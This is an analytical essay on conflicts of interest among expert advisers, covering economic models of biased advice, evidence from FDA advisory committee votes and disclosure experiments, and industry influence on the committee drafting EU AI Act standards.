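So far the engineer could say anything. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a party that may stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose the manufacturer has a test report that proves the right limit. If the report supports 60 °C, the company will publish it. The committee can then infer that a silent company's limit is below 60. A company with proof of 59 would therefore publish too, because the committee would otherwise assume a lower limit. The same reasoning applies to each lower limit. A sceptical committee that treats silence as proof of the strictest limit therefore learns the right one, however biased the company is.

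Milgrom and Roberts showed that even a credulous committee can reach the right decision if, whenever it is about to make a wrong one, some informed party prefers the right one and can prove its case. Campaign groups tend to lack the evidence to do this.

The reasoning fails when the committee can't tell whether a report exists. A company may honestly have run no test, may have avoided running one, or may have run ten and published the best. A committee that punished every company that stayed silent would punish some that had nothing to hide. Requiring companies to register tests before running them and to hand over all results would solve much of this problem.

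The value of a biased party's advice also depends on whether it costs more to disclose evidence or to conceal it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing evidence is expensive, each party may rely on the others to do it, so a decision-maker can learn less when there are more parties or when outside information is better. When concealing or falsifying evidence is expensive, one party's openness encourages the others' under some conditions. This favours compulsory reporting, as in the tobacco guidelines, over an open invitation to submit comments.

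### When nobody knows how biased the expert is

A committee rarely knows b, the size of an expert's bias. For example, it may not know whether a research grant has influenced a professor's views. Blume and colleagues summarise a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the expert may or may not be biased. An unbiased expert can reveal the exact truth when it is bad news for the industry, because a biased expert would not want to send that message. When the truth favours the industry, she cannot prove that she is unbiased, so the committee discounts what she says. Declared interests help the committee decide how much to discount her advice.

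A public minimum can still make sense when a regulator doesn't know how biased each company is. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, if large errors harm the regulator disproportionately, it does best to set one cap for all companies, whatever their mix, rather than try to sort them by offering different amounts of discretion. Large errors often do disproportionate harm in safety regulation, since one large fire can be much worse than many small inconveniences. The regulator still has to decide where to set the cap, which depends on how biased it thinks the industry is overall.

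If an agent's bias could point either way, one limit may not be enough. Laussel and Long (2019) find that when voters cannot observe a politician's preferences or the state of the world, a constitution should set both a floor and a cap on policy. They also find that the permitted range should widen as the state of the world becomes more uncertain. A standards body would need both limits if it also feared that an incumbent would choose an overly strict rule to keep out smaller rivals.

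### A committee that can run its own tests

Suppose the committee pays for a crude test that shows only whether the right limit is above or below 50 °C. The test alone cuts its expected loss from 0.083 to 0.021, without the committee asking the engineer anything. When her bias is four degrees, this is a smaller loss than any option in the table gives. If the committee also gives her discretion up to a ceiling that depends on the test result, the loss falls only slightly, to 0.019.

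The test can also make the engineer's advice less informative. With a bias of three degrees, she can credibly report one of two ranges when the committee's uncertainty spans twenty degrees. When the test narrows that span to ten, her bias doubles relative to the uncertainty, and she can no longer credibly report anything. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) found that something similar can happen when the committee keeps its own imperfect evidence private. In this example, the test still cuts the committee's loss from 0.043 to 0.021, so losing some advice is a poor reason to give up independent testing. For AI models, such testing depends on what access developers grant to public institutes.

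### Experts who have yet to find out

For new technologies, the engineer may not know the right answer either, and investigating costs money. In Ball and Gao's model, if the committee's rules give an expert little control over the decision, she has little reason to investigate. If her bias is small, the best rule sets a cap and also forbids the choices close to the one she would make without investigating. In the battery case, the committee might rule out the limit that the industry already uses by habit. A company could then accept a stricter limit or do the research to find out whether a laxer one is justified. Under some conditions, the committee even prefers a slightly biased expert to an unbiased one, because it can make staying uninformed worse for her while giving up less itself.

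Deimen and Szalay (2017) reach a different conclusion when the expert chooses what to investigate as well as how hard. If she controls the decision, she learns what is best for her and does it. If she can only advise, the committee discounts advice based on self-serving research, so she has a reason to study questions that matter to both sides. Asking for her advice can then work better than delegating the decision to her. Their model seems closer to AI, where a developer decides whether to spend its research budget on making a model more useful or on measuring the harm it might do to others.

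### Who sets the ceiling

In all of these models, one decision-maker with a clear aim sets the rules and has the final say. On a committee that works by consensus, a company with a seat both advises and helps decide, and it can object to any limit that would bind it. The argument for discretion above a minimum therefore supports minimums set by a legislature, a regulator or a body whose members have no stake in the result, but not minimums that companies help negotiate.

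The models also treat the standard as a single number that everyone measures the same way. If the manufacturer decides where on the battery to put the thermometer, the limit may mean as little as the EU's limit on tar did.

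## Whether financial ties change decisions: evidence from medicine

Economic models take the size of an expert's bias as given. Medical researchers have tried to measure it, mostly in clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment, and in the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On these committees, outside experts vote in public on questions such as whether the FDA should approve a drug, and the agency then makes the final decision.

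In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkiller. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) reports that without the votes of the advisers who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

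It looks as if the fees bought votes. But companies tend to hire specialists who already think well of their products, so these advisers might have voted the same way unpaid. They may also have been right. A sound test of influence has to deal with both possibilities, which means it needs:

1. A comparison group of people without ties who judged the same product on the same evidence. Otherwise, a committee with many conflicts may approve more drugs simply because it reviews better ones.
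2. A measure of the right decision. Extra votes for approval do harm only if some of the approvals were mistakes.
3. A way to separate influence from selection. Ideally, researchers would hand out consulting contracts at random. More realistically, they can follow the same advisers before and after they gain a tie, or study a change in the rules that removed advisers for reasons unrelated to the drugs.

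### Guidelines, committees and review articles

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues pooled the research up to February 2020 in *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They found 21 studies and calculated how much more often documents with financial conflicts recommended a drug or device than documents without them.

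| Type of document | Number compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types combined | | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

A risk ratio of 1.26 means that if guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug 50% of the time, guidelines with conflicts would recommend it 63% of the time. For each type of document on its own, the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The interval for all types combined excludes 1, but the reviewers had not planned that calculation in advance. Fifteen of the 21 studies also lack a proper comparison group, because the documents they compared may have differed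 in other ways, such as the drug they assessed.

Undeclared ties probably obscure differences between the decisions of people with financial ties and those without. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013) found that 135 of 254 Danish guideline authors (53%) had ties to companies, but only one of the 45 guidelines they worked on included a conflict-of-interest statement. A study that relied on such statements would have counted nearly all of these authors as independent.

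Other interests may matter as much as money. One study in the Cochrane review covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Those with a radiologist as an author recommended routine screening about twice as often as the others (risk ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Twelve guidelines are too few to settle the question, but the result resembles the finding that FASB members from financial services favoured fair value after leaving their employers.

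### Votes on the same drug

FDA votes allow a better comparison, because advisers with and without ties hear the same evidence. Lurie and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of 221 drug advisory meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a tie. When a vote on a specific drug was split, the researchers compared how advisers with and without ties voted at the same meeting. Advisers with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug (interval 1.03 to 1.17, from 23 meetings).

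The 10% figure concerns the adviser's own vote, although Lurie and colleagues describe it as a greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug. The effect is therefore smaller than their description suggests.

Advisers with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug (1.12 to 1.28), although their financial interest would seem to lie in voting against it. For ties to the drug's own manufacturer, the ratio was 0.74, but with only 11 meetings the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39. The FDA may also have screened out the worst conflicts of that kind. Lurie and colleagues also suggest that advisers with ties to any drug company may already be friendlier to the industry in general. If so, barring them would change some votes, but the payments would not have caused the difference.

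A larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated advisers with financial ties to one company from those with ties to several, and compared both groups with advisers who had no ties. The company whose drug is under review is called the sponsor.

| Adviser's ties | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | p-value | Approximate 95% interval implied by the p-value |
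|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04 to 2.1 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 |

If an adviser without ties votes yes 60% of the time, these odds ratios correspond to about 69%, 64% and 88%. Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties produce a bias and multiple ties do not. That is plausible, because someone who consults for five rival firms gains little by pleasing one. But the first two intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance. The advisory-board effect is much larger, but selection is also most likely there, since a company will usually pick board members who believe in its drug.

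Members with ties can also be more sceptical of a treatment than members without them. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* (2023) reports the votes of a Japanese panel that wrote a gout guideline. On one question about drug treatment, all 8 members with ties voted against treatment, compared with 16 of the 18 without ties.

### Whether the advisers with ties were wrong

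Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tried to measure whether advisers made the right decisions by comparing their votes on 416 drug evaluations with the FDA's final decisions and the sponsors' share prices. Golec and Cooper treat a recommendation that surprises investors as a probable mistake, because investors study the evidence too. When the FDA later approved a drug, advisers with financial ties were about 40% less likely than others to have voted against it. Committees with at least one such adviser made 55% of all recommendations but only 42% of the approval recommendations that surprised investors.

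Neither benchmark works well. An adviser biased towards approval is more likely to agree with the FDA when it approves a drug, whether or not the drug is good. The FDA also decides after hearing the committee's advice. Investors try to predict the vote, so a bias they already know about would not surprise them. Gaffney (2015) reports in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that the 42% amounted to 13 cases, which implies about 31 in all. If conflicts made no difference, committees with conflicts would have produced 17 of those, and chance could explain the gap. Gaffney suggests checking instead which approved drugs later proved unsafe.

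The researchers in this dispute have affiliations of their own. Golec and Cooper's report came from a George Mason University centre that accepts corporate donations and whose board of overseers included a lawyer at the drug company Pfizer. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure.

In the undated abstract of *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara describe a statistical model that estimates each adviser's skill and bias separately. Advisers with ties published more and won more public research grants. In the model, they were also more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug, but removing the ties changed that likelihood only slightly. The split between skill and bias depends on the model's assumptions, but the link between ties and skill fits the common complaint that companies and regulators want the same experts.

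### What happened when advisers with ties left

Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the advisers who had ties. Support for the drug fell at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, rose at 8 and stayed the same at 4. The recount did not reverse the result at any meeting in the study period, which ended before the painkiller meeting. Because a recount cannot show whether advisers with ties swayed the others during discussion, the researchers also checked whether committees with a larger share of such advisers favoured drugs more often. They found no relationship.

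A 2007 law came closer to a natural experiment by capping the number of waivers that let FDA advisers with conflicts take part. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found only a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, advisers with ties were less likely to vote for approval. After the law changed, the average adviser's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Less expert advisers may be worse at finding flaws in a company's data, but the drugs under review may also have changed, and the extra votes for approval were not necessarily mistakes.

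The FDA could probably have avoided some of the loss of expertise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that FDA officials generally considered word of mouth the most effective way to recruit advisers, although it could produce only a few nominations. GAO thought a wider search might have found more qualified people without conflicts. In the earlier period that Lurie and colleagues studied, 7 of the 16 committees already had disclosed conflicts in no more than 20% of appearances.

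*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether committee members' financial ties are associated with their votes. The association was much stronger for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of supporting the drug.

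Those ratios make the difference in support look larger than it is, because most speakers support the drug anyway. In a study reported by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, speakers with ties were 11% more likely to be supportive. If 85% of speakers without ties supported the drug, about 94% of those with ties would, giving an odds ratio of about 3. Selection explains at least some of the difference, since drug companies pay for some patients to travel to the meetings and have an incentive to choose those whom the drug has helped.

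Representatives in the seats reserved for patients and consumers can also have ties to industry, through advocacy groups that drug companies fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took drug-company money that year. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review, and the representatives often did not disclose the affiliation at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

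### Advice from people who have admitted a conflict

The mildest remedy is to let people with financial ties take part but have them disclose those ties. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test whether disclosure works. According to Cain's dissertation, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

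One group of advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The other two groups earned more when it was high. For one of those two, the suggestion had a note under it in large bold type disclosing this incentive to the estimator.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Disclosure roughly doubled the gap between advisers with a conflict and those without one, from $3.68 to $7.68. Estimators generally did not discount the advice enough to make up for this bias.

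Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, like the battery engineer who adds eight degrees when the committee subtracts four. Or they may feel that a warning has freed them from the duty to be fair, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

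People are also bad at ignoring a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the US population, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no detectable difference.

Later experiments produced conflicting results, and none exactly repeated the coin-jar study. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice, as did Sah when a professional norm put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these studies made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew that the true value lay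 within a narrow range, and feedback often exposed those who went outside it. Cain was defending an earlier result, but the objection seems fair. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

Conditions on a standards committee fall somewhere between those in these experiments. Its members may deal with each other for years, so a company could damage its reputation by exaggerating. But if a company persuades the committee that a requirement is infeasible, the committee drops the requirement and may never learn whether the company was right.

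Disclosure can also pressure the listener. Cain and Banker cite experiments in which people became more likely to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would have looked like an accusation. The effect weakened when they could decide out of the adviser's sight. Committees could respond by using secret ballots, though this would make their decisions less transparent.

### Recusal and the conflicted minority

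Recusal is rare at the FDA. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) covers 17 meetings about opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. Of 496 invitations to committee members, 15 ended in recusal. The FDA also granted one waiver, to an adviser who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms, and let members take part seven times despite relationships that might look improper. Outsiders cannot judge whether 15 was too few, because the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it assesses financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

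Recusal can also remove the only expert on the subject. When an FDA committee discussed the heart risks of a diabetes drug called muraglitazar, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Some guideline panels use partial recusal to avoid this. Under the *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* (2025), members with significant conflicts help assess the evidence but take no part in discussing or voting on the final recommendations. The panel that wrote *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* (2026) saw no need to bar anyone from voting, but it made sure members knew of a colleague's conflict when that colleague spoke, and it let no one extract data from their own study or assess its quality.

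The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 report *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* says panel members should have no conflicts of interest where possible. If a panel cannot do without people who have conflicts, they should be a minority, and no chair or co-chair should have one. Unlike a balance cap, this limit counts a professor with a consulting contract as conflicted, even if a standards body might seat that professor under "general interest". The rule is stricter for chairs because they decide what to discuss and when to vote, which gives them more influence than ordinary members.

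An international panel on milk allergy based its policy on the rule. An independent, anonymous committee judged that most of the panel's members and one co-chair had no conflict of interest, according to the *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk* (2022) guideline.

Others have adopted such a rule without following it. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) identified 41 organisations that said they required a majority of members without conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most members disclosed financial ties to companies.

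### From drug votes to technical standards

Most of the ties in these studies are shares or side income, such as consulting fees. A company's delegate on a standards committee gets a full salary from the company and may have instructions on how to vote. The nearest equivalent at the FDA is an adviser who sits on one sponsor's advisory board, so the bias on a standards committee is probably larger than the 10% that Lurie and colleagues found. The medical evidence doesn't show how much larger, because FDA committees do not give company employees a vote. Their industry representatives only advise, and in April 2025 the agency said it would remove even them wherever the law allowed.

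Pham-Kanter's reassuring result for advisers with ties to several companies probably does not apply to standard-setting. A drug vote helps one company and may hurt its rivals, so an adviser's ties can cancel out. A strict safety standard imposes costs on all the companies it covers, so each additional one a consultant works for adds a reason to prefer a weaker standard.

Removing advisers with ties did not reverse any result, but that finding depends on majority voting. A shift of three votes out of thirteen often leaves a majority intact. The same shift could change the outcome under a two-thirds rule, and under consensus a single objector might block a decision.

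Voting records also leave out much of what happens when a committee writes a text. An FDA committee cannot change the drug it reviews, so disagreement tends to appear in the vote, but a standards committee can weaken a requirement until every member accepts it and then adopt it unanimously. Lurie and colleagues had to exclude unanimous votes from their comparison of individual advisers because such votes cannot show whether people with ties behave differently.

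The trade-off between independence and expertise also applies outside medicine, and may be worse in a new field with fewer experts to choose from. The problem with patient and consumer representatives applies too. If a committee includes an advocacy group to balance industry members, it needs to know who funds the group.

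## Whether company seats weakened European AI standards

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce the risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level. The Act doesn't specify how much bias makes a hiring tool unacceptable, or how closely the tool's training data must match the applicants it screens. It leaves these details to harmonised standards, which employees of AI companies help write.

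In *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell's observation that the EU had never used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. Earlier standards covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire, which engineers can settle in a laboratory, but engineers have no special authority on what makes a hiring decision fair. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has also pointed to ambiguous wording in the Act, which leaves more for the people writing the standards to decide.

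### How a draft becomes a standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. Both are private associations of national standards institutes, from 34 countries according to Euronews (2025). They had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission reportedly did not ask ETSI, the third recognised organisation, because the Commission thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. A separate code covers general-purpose models.

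JTC 21's five working groups write the drafts. The national institutes nominate the experts in these groups, who speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country. The institutes then vote on the draft. Each institute settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, which can include companies, universities and charities. No company has a vote at JTC 21, but company staff can write the text and then help decide how several countries vote on it.

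Each draft also goes through a public enquiry. The enquiry on the quality-management standard ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Countries could vote and comment, and seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), could comment. Normally a formal vote follows, and the Commission then decides whether to cite the finished standard in the Official Journal.

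By February 2026, seven European Commission officials had registered with JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings, explain the Act and look for problems that would later prevent a standard from being cited, but they do not vote or draft standards.

Outsiders can see little of the committee's work. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the participating organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants who pass on information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal another person's identity or affiliation without that person's consent. The committee's online platform shows which national institute appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on the interests the experts represent.

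According to the Observatory, participants at JTC 21 hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent. ICANN, by contrast, requires consultants to name their client before joining a discussion.

### How one company can speak through several countries

Suppose a US software company has offices in Dublin, Paris and Berlin. It can multiply its presence in four steps:

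1. It joins the standards institute in each of the three countries. The membership fees are a minor expense for a multinational, though not for a small firm or a charity.
2. It places an employee on each institute's AI committee, where that person helps to settle the national position.
3. Each institute nominates the employee to a JTC 21 working group. The company now has three people in the room, listed under three countries.
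4. When the institutes vote on the draft, the same three employees can argue for it, or against it, in three mirror committees.

The Observatory identified four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, four from IBM, four from Huawei and two from Amazon. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, so Microsoft could not decide Ireland's vote on its own. But the head decides what to stress, when to ask a question and how firmly to object.

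Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European Consumer Organisation, told the Observatory that she had seen an expert defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. An unnamed expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to say much the same thing, and said "you realise they all have the same line manager."

The few national committees that publish their membership have a similar mix. Industry makes up more than half of the French committee, and civil society 4%. In the UK, which still takes part despite Brexit, two of the 89 members came from civil society. The Dutch committee listed 30 industry members out of 52, and more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

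Nestlé's staff were similarly spread across delegations at Codex, but Codex publishes delegates' employers. The Observatory had to work out the pattern from social media.

The committee also held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national institute chooses the venue and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin. Hosting or sponsoring a plenary may earn a company some goodwill, but nobody has linked it to a change in a draft standard.

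### Two counts of the same committee

The Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people described, by themselves or others, as taking part in JTC 21, and found 143.

| Group | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Thirteen months later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Its source was a questionnaire the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

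The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If consultants with several clients count as independents, corporate employees fall to 38% of the Observatory's sample and everyone else makes up 62%, which matches the Commission's result. The Commission did not say how the questionnaire classified consultants. Some may be independent, while others may work mostly for one software company, and the committee's rules do not require them to say which.

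Both counts also depend on who chose to be counted. The Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200 and the Observatory classified everyone correctly, industry and consultants together could make up between 39% and 68%, depending on the affiliations of the 57 people it did not find. The questionnaire may have missed people too, and the membership could have changed in the months between the two counts. The questionnaire's full results are on a platform that only participants can open, so outsiders can't check the response rate.

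Neither count measures who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the standards.

### The Commission's defence of industry's role

The Commission calls a large industry presence "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". Companies know how their systems work and are the main users of the finished standards.

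The Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut out every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable argument against requiring JTC 21's experts to cut ties with companies, but it doesn't apply to the Observatory's other requests. Publishing experts' employers and consultants' clients would not exclude anyone. The Commission said it would have to assess how disclosure affected CEN and CENELEC's business model, which relies partly on selling standards, but publishing a list of participants would be unlikely to reduce those sales.

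The Commission also pays for some opposition to industry. EU law recognises four organisations that represent interests with little money for standards work. On average they receive these sums a year, for work on all kinds of standards:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
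| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, which are central to the Act. ETUC has led the inclusiveness group since its creation, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Only ECOS seems to mostly observe. Children's rights and equality organisations also take part, and the Commission says that clearly more civil society experts are involved than for other product safety laws.

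None of the four has a vote, but they have a formal right to give an opinion on a draft. In slides published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC called this right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". To influence the vote, ETUC would have to persuade the national institutes one by one, and it noted that it did not have 34 experts to send to them. Microsoft or IBM would have to do the same, but they already have offices and staff in many of the institutes' countries.

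### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Judging whether companies weakened the standards requires reading the texts. The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and later served as JTC 21's editor for the European standard on the same subject.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. An unnamed expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told the Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard to use 42001 for this purpose. They had some good reasons, since a company that already followed 42001 elsewhere would not need a second system for Europe, and agreements between the European and international bodies favour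 international standards that meet European requirements.

However, 42001 did not meet those requirements. The committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained that the standard deals with organisations and their processes, while the Act deals with products. "Risk" in the standard also means what might happen to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

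Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants with disabilities. Fixing it would cost €300,000, and the company expects complaints about the fault to cost it €50,000. If the company considers only risks to itself, it has a reason to leave the fault alone, but the Act requires it to start with the harm to the applicants. The same unnamed expert said the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged it internationally until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

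JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The Commission also ruled that 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. The resulting standard, EN 18286, follows the structure of Article 17 instead of the usual template for management standards, according to BSI (2026), the UK's national standards body. In its comparison, BSI found that 42001 does not address a strategy for complying with the Act, which is one of the first things Article 17 requires.

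The public record shows most clearly that the big companies did not get the text they reportedly wanted, even though one of their employees was the editor. The attempt to move the standard away from the Act failed, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The Commission's power to refuse citation probably helped, because a standard that copied 42001 would have been little use to a company that wanted the presumption of conformity.

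But EN 18286 could still be weaker than it would have been without company drafters. The working group agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Members may have agreed because the text was good, or because the group had removed whatever anyone refused to accept. The earlier drafts could settle this, but they are confidential.

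EN 18286 also regulates procedures more than results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told the Observatory that a company could complete every required step to reduce bias and still sell a system that discriminates. The standards on datasets and bias will cover this in more detail, but in November 2025 the working group responsible only "tentatively" expected working drafts of both by the end of the year.

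### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had produced. They used a checklist that CEN and CENELEC had agreed with the Commission. Under this checklist, for instance, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. For earlier laws, the Commission had used consultants from EY to assess standards. EY works for technology companies and had people on JTC 21, so reviewing the drafts in-house avoided a conflict of interest.

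The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These findings are the best evidence that the drafts were not good enough at that stage, but they are weak evidence that companies were responsible, because the Commission did not tell the Ombudsman who had written the faulty passages, or even whether they contained too little detail or too much.

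If the drafts were too vague, company preferences are one possible cause. Hallensleben said that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. But the drafts could have been vague even without lobbying, because researchers lack reliable ways to measure some of what the Act demands, and many of the volunteer experts had never written a standard before.

Companies had more influence over the texts JTC 21 started from. More than a third of the standards on its work programme closely resembled international ones. The Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. The tobacco research association CORESTA played a similar part in ISO's cigarette test. Consumer and union groups with a place at JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the international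 committee, so some first see a text after its main ideas are in place.

The same unnamed expert said that lobbying by technology companies often limited international AI standards to recommendations, which companies can ignore. The law discourages this at JTC 21, because only requirements help give a company the presumption of conformity. Companies would therefore gain little if the European committee copied the international texts unchanged.

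Several of the Observatory's more serious allegations remain unproven. Dornier's account, given under her own name, supports part of the claim that employees of one company pose as a consensus of several countries. The Observatory relies on unnamed sources for its claims that companies prolonged disputes on purpose and pay consultants to fill national committees in countries where they have no office. Those sources may well be telling the truth, since the confidentiality rules give them a reason to stay anonymous, but they disagreed with the companies they described, and the Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying.

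A researcher with access to the platform could test most of this by matching each change in a draft to the comment that prompted it, and each comment to its author's employer. CEN and CENELEC have the drafts but do not list employers or give outsiders access.

### Late standards and a faster procedure

The committee was supposed to finish by August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC said the work would continue into 2026. In slides for EU governments, published by the Council of the EU, they attributed the delay to the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time it takes to build consensus, and the arrival of many experts who were new to drafting.

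The Observatory's sources also cited the dispute over 42001, which delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some suspected that large companies welcomed the delay because they wanted to keep the work at the international level. But the dispute could have lasted that long even if no one wanted a delay, since adopting an existing standard would have been quicker if it had fitted the Act.

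Whatever caused it, the delay benefited companies that wanted more time. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them. People who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime go without those protections. A late standard can therefore do as much harm for a year or two as a weak one, and counting seats or votes would not reveal that harm. Small firms also lose if they have to prepare for the Act without knowing what compliance involves, while large firms can hire lawyers to estimate what it will require.

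In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure, as they explained in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a standard came out in favour, the institutes could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

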